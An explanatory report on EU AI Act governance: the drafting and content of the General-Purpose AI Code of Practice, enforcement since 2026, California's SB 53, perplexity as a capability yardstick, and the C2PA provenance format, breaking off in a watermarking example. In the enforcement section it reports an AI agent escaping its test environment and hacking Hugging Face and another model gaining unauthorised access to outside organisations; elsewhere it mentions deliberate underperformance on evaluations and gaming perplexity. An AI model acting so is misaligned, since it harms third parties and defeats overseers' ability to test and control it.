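The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems only. Providers of general-purpose AI models may instead rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, 23 days before these providers' duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all of them. The longest chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

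### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission's AI Office invited interested parties to take part in July 2024. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, including three chairs: Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online, according to the Commission.

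In JTC 21, employees of AI firms can write clauses themselves. For the Code, the chairs wrote the text and everyone else commented, either in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Anyone could read the drafts of November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

The companies that would have to follow the Code still had better access than other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the invited firms were American. The roughly 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool, and could not speak or write comments during many meetings. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. The investigation relied partly on anonymous insiders, but the Commission's announcements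 confirm the provider workshops. Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be true, since a small group meeting with the chairs has more influence than a large audience submitting questions.

The campaigners also objected to the consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting. Fortuna reported in June 2025 that the campaigners were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft promote its Copilot assistant in France. Insiders said the consultants summarised comments for the drafters, so they had some influence over what the chairs read, though nobody has shown that they distorted the comments.

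### What changed between drafts

The clearest dispute was over which risks every provider of an advanced model must assess. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft separated mandatory "systemic" risks from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. The third draft moved it there.

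The final text requires providers to treat four risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Discrimination remains among the examples that a provider must draw on when looking for further risks, so the provider decides whether to treat it as systemic.

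The companies got what they asked for, but they also had a legal argument. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced abilities, and a small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants. The high-risk rules cover much of that harm, though only from December 2027. The drafts don't show whether the law or the lobbying persuaded the chairs.

Safety commitments fell from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) to 10 in the final text. Drafters can merge commitments without weakening them, so the drop alone is weak evidence of concessions. Some wording changes in the copyright chapter were clearer concessions. The third draft, for example, replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about it.

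Others thought the Code went too far. Fortuna reported that the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object, and Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found that most of European industry wanted less regulation. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) argued that officials had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large American signatories, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission, and the two were writing to influence the final draft, but their argument about incentives is sound because a voluntary code needs signatures in a way that a standard doesn't.

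### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta still has to obey the Act. A provider that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies, so it has to design its own evidence and persuade the AI Office to accept it. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

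A signatory has less protection than a firm that follows a cited harmonised standard, because the Code carries no presumption of conformity. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its opening page. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed only that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission may also give a code general validity across the EU, which would let it judge non-signatories by the same text, as Nemitz and Oueslati point out.

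Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code went through no vote before the chairs handed it over. This made the process much faster, with about nine months between the chairs' appointment and publication, but it left the decisions to a few people and the officials who appointed them.

### The safety chapter, step by step

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with the Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how the developer will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. The developer must complete it at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it, so the Office sees it about a week before release at the latest.

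The engineers then identify the model's risks, starting with the four mandatory ones, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. In a cyberattack scenario, for example, a criminal with little training might use the model to break into a hospital's network.

Next, developers evaluate the model. They must try hard to bring out its full abilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. The Code requires them to at least match the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model, and to reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

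The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The developer then compares it with its acceptance criteria. For the four mandatory risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, and the developer must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.

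If the risk is too high, the developer has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards against misuse can include filtering requests, training the model to refuse some of them, or giving access only to vetted users. Security measures protect the model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The Code is unusually specific about security and calls for 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who has access. The chairs could copy settled practices from the long-established field of computer security, but they had no equivalent for deciding how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

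Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. It explains why the risks are acceptable and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers must usually update the report on their most capable models every six months. Once they learn that their model was involved in a serious incident, they must report the incident within two days if it disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

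### What the developer still decides

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Four risks that everyone must assess | Whether other risks, such as discrimination, are systemic |
| Evaluate | Rigorous tests, normally with outside evaluators | Which tests to run and which outsiders to appoint |
| Accept | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
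| Protect | Defence against insiders and well-equipped private hackers | Whether to defend against governments' hackers as well |
| Release | No release if the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Publish | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks | What counts as needed, and what to leave out |

The third row matters most. Suppose two developers test equally capable models on a simulated company network, and each model breaks in on 3 of 20 attempts. Developer A's danger tier starts at any successful break-in without human help, so A has to add safeguards. Developer B's tier starts at success in half of all attempts. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 38%, but that is still under 50%, so B can release its model as it is.

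The two providers of hiring software that chose limits of 5% and 10% were in much the same position, though B has to do more than they would. It must justify its tier in writing, publish at least a summary where this helps to manage the risk, and let outsiders test the model. The AI Office receives the full justification and can challenge it, but B does not need the Office's approval before release.

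The Code's glossary also gives developers collective influence. It defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The drafters expected only 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. If those firms all loosened their testing, best practice would loosen too. The Code counters this by often requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. An academic group that publishes a better test can therefore raise the requirement, as long as the AI Office notices the test and insists on it.

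### What came from the laboratories

Companies had been writing documents of this kind for almost two years before the Code appeared. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by their dangerous abilities and tied stricter safeguards to each level. Anthropic promised to define the next level before any model reached the current one. The Code similarly requires a tier that the model has not reached. The policy also required new tests at regular points during training and a buffer in case tests missed something. The Code includes both, as "trigger points" and the safety margin.

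OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. These are close to the Code's four mandatory risks. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk.

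This borrowing was sensible in one way, because only the laboratories had tried to run such a process on a frontier model. It also led the chairs to adopt the laboratories' basic arrangement, in which the developer defines the danger level and judges its own model against it.

But the Code goes further than the companies' own frameworks in several ways. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked, while three months later the Code's chairs kept harmful manipulation on their list. OpenAI's revised framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, an exception the Code does not contain. The Code's signatories agree to send unredacted reports to a regulator and to report incidents by fixed deadlines, neither of which the early frameworks required. They also promise not to take legal action against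 outside evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules.

### Interpretation after publication

The Code's text has not changed since July 2025, but officials and companies are still working out what it means. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. In October 2026 the Commission published a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

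Commitment 8 divides that responsibility into four roles. A board committee or independent body oversees the work. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors, or their equivalent, check that the system works. A company that follows this model in full can presume that it has met the Code's measure on responsibilities, but following the Code creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

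The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret the Code's commitment on risk responsibility and what providers should do first. It analyses the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares its measures with practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist for the measure on responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification.

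A report like this does not bind a court, but a compliance officer will be tempted to treat a checklist published by the regulator as the rule, because departing from it invites questions. Such checklists therefore add in practice to the text that thirteen experts wrote in public, without a comparable round of drafts and comments. The chairs had asked for a more regular process, with a review about every two years involving independent experts and other interested parties, and continuous guidance from the AI Office.

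### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, require safeguards and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Another regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to examine it.

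The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

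Two incidents that summer made the safety questions urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing'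 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which would favour a company whose unreleased model misbehaved in a test. But the same article keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act, and Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Both companies also signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. This makes it easier for the Commission to question them, but it can fine a company only for breaking the Act or refusing to cooperate, not for breaking the voluntary Code.

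Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its capacity to enforce the rules is more limited than its legal powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. In an open letter described by Uuk, three research and advocacy groups argue that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. For developer B and its 50% tier, enforcement depends on someone in the evaluation unit reading the justification, doubting it and being able to rerun the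 test.

### The Frontier Model Forum and SB 53

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports on how its members set risk thresholds, test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports help engineers because they describe working practice in more detail than the Code does. They have no legal force, and no public body or national committee votes on them.

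Standards and industry best practices can still matter in law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

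SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, but does not make it adopt any particular standard or set a level of acceptable risk. A company could meet this requirement by citing Forum reports that it helped to write. As with the Code's glossary, the leading developers would then supply much of the material used to judge them. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it helps shape what counts as industry consensus through the Forum.

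Before 2026, a laboratory that quietly dropped a promise in its framework faced criticism at most. Under California's law, the attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer does not follow its published framework, and the developer must explain any material change within 30 days. The law gives careful companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The maximum penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be large.

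### Perplexity as a yardstick

Under both the Code and SB 53, each developer chooses its own measure of danger. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed over a common measure. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

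Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The measure uses only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th one. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

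The measure is attractive because it gives a single number, needs no judgement about which abilities are dangerous, and tends to improve as developers train larger models on more text. It also avoids a weakness of the EU's threshold, which measures the computing power used to train a model and not what the model can do. The Code's chairs warned that hundreds of models could soon pass that threshold of $10^{25}$ operations.

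Companies would need to measure perplexity per character rather than per token to compare their models fairly, because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a natural logarithm of −500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities per token are 7.4 and 12.2, although they predicted the text equally well. The companies would also have to agree on the passages and keep them secret, because a model that has seen the text in training may predict it almost perfectly.

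On 4 December Anthropic published its own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model a far better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company near a perplexity limit could use it to keep increasing its model's abilities. A company could also game the measure directly, for instance by training a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other skills.

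Perplexity would be a weak safeguard as the only limit. A model that broke into the simulated network on every attempt could have the same perplexity as one that never succeeded. Tests of particular abilities, like the Code's tiers, would show the difference, but they leave room for the kind of choice that separated developers A and B, and companies can dispute each result. It seems more workable to use perplexity as an early warning and ability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

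A limit on perplexity would first restrain the company best at learning from large amounts of text, while a limit based on completed tasks would first restrain the one that gets the most from reinforcement learning. Each company therefore has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

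## How did an industry coalition build a format for content provenance?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that writes a file format called Content Credentials. The format attaches a signed record to a photograph, video, sound recording or document, listing where the file came from and what software has done to it, a history known as provenance. It works only if different companies follow it in the same way, so that one company's website can read the record made by another company's camera. The AI Act ties the duty to mark synthetic content partly to technical standards, so the format is an obvious candidate for firms that need a way to comply.

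### Who founded the coalition and who runs it

Digital photographs have long carried notes on the date, the camera and sometimes the place, but anyone can rewrite those notes without leaving a trace. The Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, had been building a better way to record the history of digital media, and Project Origin had been doing the same for news. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a firm that sells image verification, formed C2PA to write a single open standard, according to the timeline in C2PA's *News*. The coalition released a draft that September and its first full specification in January 2022.

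Eleven organisations now sit on the steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024, and TikTok in July 2026. Arm has moved down one membership tier and Intel has moved down two, according to C2PA's *Membership* page. The BBC is the only news organisation on the committee, and no civil society group has a seat.

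The table draws on a C2PA presentation about how to join and on the fees and powers set out in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025). The foundation is the non-profit that gives the coalition its legal form.

| Tier | How to enter | Annual fee | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $35,000 | Runs the coalition, approves every final specification, votes in working groups |
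| General | By application | $5,000 | Votes in working groups |
| Contributor | Open to all | None | Helps with drafting where the steering committee allows it, but has no part in formal votes |

An earlier version of the Joint Development Foundation's agreement set the steering fee at $27,000. Members in the two paid tiers must also pay to join the Linux Foundation, though C2PA (2025) offers non-profits a separate rate.

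Members look for consensus first. If they can't reach it, a proposal needs votes from 75% of active voting members, with one vote per organisation. On a steering committee of eleven active members, nine must agree, so any three can block a specification. The technical working group drafts the specifications. Its 37 general members could in theory outvote the eleven steering members, because 36 of the 48 votes would be enough, but the steering committee must still approve what the group drafts.

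Companies therefore vote directly on the text, which they cannot do in JTC 21. Anyone can read and use the finished specification without paying a royalty.

### From assertion to signature

An assertion is a single statement about a file, for example that a camera created it or that someone cropped it. The specification defined 20 standard kinds of assertion in September 2025, and companies may add their own. According to C2PA (2025), every record needs at least two assertions: a list of the actions performed on the file, and a hash that ties the record to it.

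A hash is a number of fixed length that a program computes from any amount of data. SHA-256, one of the functions the format uses, produces a hash of 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash. There are about $10^{77}$ possible hashes, so in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one.

The device or program that makes the record then builds a claim, which lists the assertions along with a hash of each, and signs it. In symbols:

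$$C = \big(H(a_1), H(a_2), \dots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(C)$$

where *H* is the hash function, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the assertions, *C* is the claim, *k* is the signer's secret key and *s* is the signature. One assertion, say $a_1$, contains the hash of the file itself.

If a forger alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in $a_1$. The forger can correct $a_1$, but then the hash of $a_1$ no longer matches the one in the claim. Correcting the claim invalidates the signature, and only someone with the key *k* can make a new one. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the coalition publicly calls a Content Credential.

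Anyone can check the signature with a public key that matches the secret one. To learn whose key it is, the checking software reads a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. Because certificates expire, the signer can get a time stamp from a separate service, which proves that the record existed while the certificate was still valid.

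### One photograph, from camera to reader

When a photographer photographs a flooded street, the camera records that it created the picture and adds a thumbnail, details about itself and possibly the location. It computes the hash, signs the claim and writes the manifest into the image file. A camera without an internet connection can't get a time stamp on the spot, but someone can add one later if the certificate has not expired.

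The photographer then opens the picture in an editing program, which checks the camera's record and notes the result. The program lists the original as an "ingredient", meaning an earlier file that went into the new one, and records each edit, such as a crop. If the photographer used AI to remove a lamp post, the program labels that edit as made with AI. The exported picture has a new hash, so the program signs a new claim with its own certificate and keeps the camera's record inside the new record.

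The new file does not usually include the original picture, so nobody who receives it can recompute the hash that the camera signed. According to C2PA's explainer, a reader sees only that the program checked the original when adding it. The photographer can also delete the location from the record, but the new claim must then record that something is missing.

Next, the newspaper's website makes smaller copies for phones. Each copy has a different hash and needs its own signed record. The coalition's default trust list covers hardware and software, so it can show which publishing system signed the record but may not identify the newspaper. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the *Origin Verified News Publishers List* to identify publishers. It includes Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ.

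A reader's software starts with the newest record. It checks the signature, the time stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. It then checks the assertions and the ingredients, and finally compares the file with its hash. The table shows the possible results, using the terms in C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

| Result | What the software found | What the reader can conclude |
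|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything matches, and the signer is on the trust list | An approved product signed the file, and the protected parts have not changed since |
| Valid | Everything matches, but the signer may not be on the list | Whoever holds the key signed the file, and the protected parts have not changed since |
| Invalid | Something does not match | Someone changed the file or record after signing, or software damaged it |
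| No record | Nothing | Nobody signed the file, or someone or something removed the record |

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that the protected content has not changed since. The signer it identifies is normally a product rather than a person. In version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, C2PA removed named people from the core format and set up the default trust list for hardware and software. The flood picture's record can therefore show that a particular make of camera signed it, but not who was holding the camera. Other groups have written extensions that add a person's identity.

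"Has not changed" applies only to the data that went into the hash. The specification allows a signer to leave some parts of a file out of the hash, including the older metadata fields where photographers often put captions. If the signer leaves those fields out, someone could rewrite a caption without breaking the signature.

The signature does not prove that the picture is true. If the photographer had staged the scene, the camera would have produced an equally valid record. A website can also put a genuine picture next to a false story. C2PA acknowledges that its software checks whether a record is intact and comes from a listed signer, not whether it is accurate. Signing does make publishers more accountable, since one that signs a misleading picture will find it hard to deny having published it. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) similarly argue in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve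 the Trust Problem* that people still have to decide for themselves what to believe.

The coalition's advice on files with no record is inconsistent. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust them and warns against assuming anything from a missing record alone. In its 2026 guidance for organisations, it says to treat such files "cautiously". The explainer's advice is better while records remain rare. If one in five genuine photographs started out with a record and platforms removed nine in ten of those records, 98% of genuine photographs would reach readers without one, and readers could infer almost nothing from a missing record.

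### When a platform drops the record

Suppose a reader posts the flood picture on a social network, which shrinks and compresses it so that it loads faster. The picture looks the same, but the file's data have changed, so the hash no longer matches. A platform that supports the format could check the old record, add the resizing to the list of actions and sign a new record. Other platforms will usually discard the record or leave a broken one, so the reader's friends can't see the picture's history.

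In its 2025 answer to critics, the coalition accepts that older platforms routinely remove or corrupt records, but it gives no figures. A simple and fair test would be to upload a few hundred signed files to each large platform, download them again, and count how many still have a working record and how many show it to users. The 2026 guidance leaves this kind of testing to buyers, advising them to ask vendors to demonstrate that records survive the buyer's own workflow. It names LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display the records. Their owners, Microsoft and Google, are on the steering committee.

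C2PA has also designed a way to recover lost records. The signer stores a copy of the record in an online repository and links the picture to it with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a number computed from the picture's appearance that changes little after compression. Software can use the watermark or the fingerprint to look up the record. Fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

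A recovered record is weaker evidence than one that stayed in the file. Its hash matches the newspaper's version, so it cannot confirm that the compressed copy is free of small alterations. Readers would have to compare the copy by eye with the thumbnail in the record or with the newspaper's own picture.

### The trust list and who can be refused

Anyone can write software that produces Content Credentials, but a product needs a certificate from a listed authority to get the "trusted" result. According to C2PA, those authorities may issue certificates only to products that have passed its conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025. The programme also covers certificate authorities and the software that checks records. Applicants sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet the specification and the security requirements.

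The programme started with two assurance levels, which reflect how well a product protects its signing key and its records. The authority writes the level into the certificate. A particular device may receive a lower level than its model could reach, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*.

C2PA describes a place on its list of approved products as an "independent signal" of quality, which overstates the independence of the check, at least for the early entries. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a talk given shortly before the launch, reports that applicants would at first assert their own compliance, because audits were complex and the coalition wanted to start quickly. Signing a legal agreement makes a false assertion riskier but does not replace a laboratory test.

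The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. The comparison fits compatibility better than security, because users soon notice when two devices fail to connect, but a poorly protected signing key works normally until somebody misuses it.

The coalition can refuse entry at several points. The steering committee approves new members and can expel one with a 75% vote, which the member can appeal only on procedural grounds. C2PA can keep a certificate authority off the trust list for not meeting the certificate policy, and a product off the approved list for insufficient evidence. A refused firm can still use the format, but its files will show as "valid" and not "trusted". Slow processing could temporarily have the same effect. In May 2026, more than 120 further companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned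 buyers of a queue.

Older products have a temporary way round this. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verify tool known certificate list*, the public checking tool relied on an interim list of certificates before the programme existed, and C2PA was due to freeze that list on 1 January 2026. Certificates on it keep working until they expire.

C2PA also wants a formal international standard. In September 2024, it edited version 2.1 to prepare the text for ISO. Its steering committee decides whether to submit a specification to another standards body. At ISO, national standards bodies vote on drafts, so organisations outside the coalition would gain a say over the text for the first time. However, an ISO edition could be out of date soon after it appears, because C2PA published versions 2.0 to 2.3 within two years and had reached 2.4 by July 2026. In its July 2026 guidance,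 the coalition still directed readers to its own version.

### Adoption, and a camera that failed

In February 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. That figure probably includes organisations that have joined the wider movement, whether or not they sell a working product. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which is much easier to join than the steering committee, had already reached 5,000 members. The conformance programme provides a firmer figure, with 54 products from 31 companies having passed by 14 May 2026. Many more products use the format without having gone through the programme, so 54 is a minimum.

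The camera makers Sony, Canon, Nikon, Fujifilm and Leica are members of the coalition, as are the phone makers Google, Samsung, Huawei and vivo. Apple is not on the membership list. Sony's PXW-Z300 was the first camcorder to support the format for video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. Sony also lets newsrooms send outsiders a link that shows a picture's record. OpenAI joined the steering committee in May 2024 and now offers a public verification tool.

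When an image generator supports the format, it attaches a signed record that identifies the picture as AI-generated and gives the time and the name of the tool that created it. This helps only with cooperative companies, and a person who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no record or remove the record afterwards. The format is better at helping honest photographers prove their pictures are genuine than at catching fakes.

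None of these figures measures how many signed pictures reach readers with their records intact. A camera maker can pass the programme even if every social network its customers use removes the records.

That use depends on cameras signing only what they should, which an incident with Nikon's Z6 III camera put in doubt in September 2025. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, attributes the incident to a failure in how the hardware managed its signing key. When a signer can no longer be trusted, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate, and software that checks the certificate's status will then reject new signatures.

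Revocation works badly for older pictures. A time stamp shows that a record existed before the revocation, which normally protects honest photographers. But if the camera was already signing things it should not have, a false picture from that period would have an equally good time stamp. The checker must then accept or reject the honest and false pictures together, unless other evidence distinguishes them.

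C2PA has not commissioned an independent review of its specification. It points instead to two public assessments, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the US National Security Agency and its partners. It also reports that version 2.1 fixed every security weakness that outsiders had disclosed by then. These assessments and fixes concern the specification, but the Nikon case suggests that the products using it are the weaker point.

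### Privacy and exclusion

The best-known privacy objection comes from WITNESS, a human rights group that is a general member of the coalition and broadly supports transparency rules for AI. Masnick, in *c2pa*, a collection of posts on the Techdirt blog, retells a scenario from WITNESS's 2026 report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports Content Credentials because her distributors require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The record in her footage could expose her even though she has not used AI.

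C2PA replies that its core specification leaves out people's identities, that users should control what a record includes, and that software used later can remove sensitive items. Its explainer gives the example of a human rights organisation that deletes a witness's details from protest footage before using it as evidence.

These protections work only if the filmmaker knows what her software records and its maker offers the controls. Leaving out her name may not be enough, because an authority can issue a certificate to one particular camera or copy of a program, and two files signed with the same certificate very likely came from the same source. If she had published one film under her own name, an investigator could connect the anonymous footage to it.

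The recovery system adds to the risk. A platform that strips records accidentally protects anonymous sources, but a watermark or fingerprint can undo that protection by leading back to the stored record. C2PA lets each repository's operator set its own privacy policy. Some lookups send the operator the whole picture and others send only an identifier, but either could reveal which pictures someone is checking. Durable records are useful for the flood photograph but dangerous for the filmmaker, who may not know whether her software creates them.

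The other main objection is that the format will create two classes of media, with small or poor producers in the lower one. C2PA answers that this is not its intention, that the specification is free, and that open-source tools let organisations of any size adopt it. This is true of the format but only partly true of the trust list, because a small developer must also complete the programme and pay for certificates, whose price varies with the authority and the assurance level. A freelance photographer with an older camera has no signature to offer.

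The effect on them depends on how newspapers, platforms and courts treat unsigned files, which C2PA does not control. C2PA's guidance to be cautious about missing records contradicts its explainer by encouraging a two-class outcome. The coalition could at least make its advice consistent and tell organisations to treat an unsigned picture as they did before Content Credentials existed, by checking who sent it and whether other evidence supports it.

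## How did lawmakers decide how AI-generated content must be marked?

Invisible watermarks, visible labels, databases of past output and signed records such as Content Credentials can all show that a file came from an AI system. The EU, California and China all want people to be able to recognise AI-generated content, but their lawmakers differed in how much of the engineering they decided themselves. The EU listed four qualities that a mark must have and left the technique to a voluntary code. California wrote the contents of the mark into a statute. China issued a mandatory standard that sets the size of the label and the names of the data fields.

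### How a watermark hides in text

A watermark is a change to the content itself that people don't notice but software can detect. In a picture it can be a faint pattern spread across the pixels, so it remains when a website discards the metadata. In text, the generator has to hide the pattern in its choice of words.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a well-known method in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then nudges the model slightly towards green tokens. Readers notice little, because several words usually fit. A detector that has the key repeats the sorting, counts the green tokens and computes a score:

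$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T}}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text without the watermark scores close to zero.

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that the nudge raises the green share of the model's writing to 65%.

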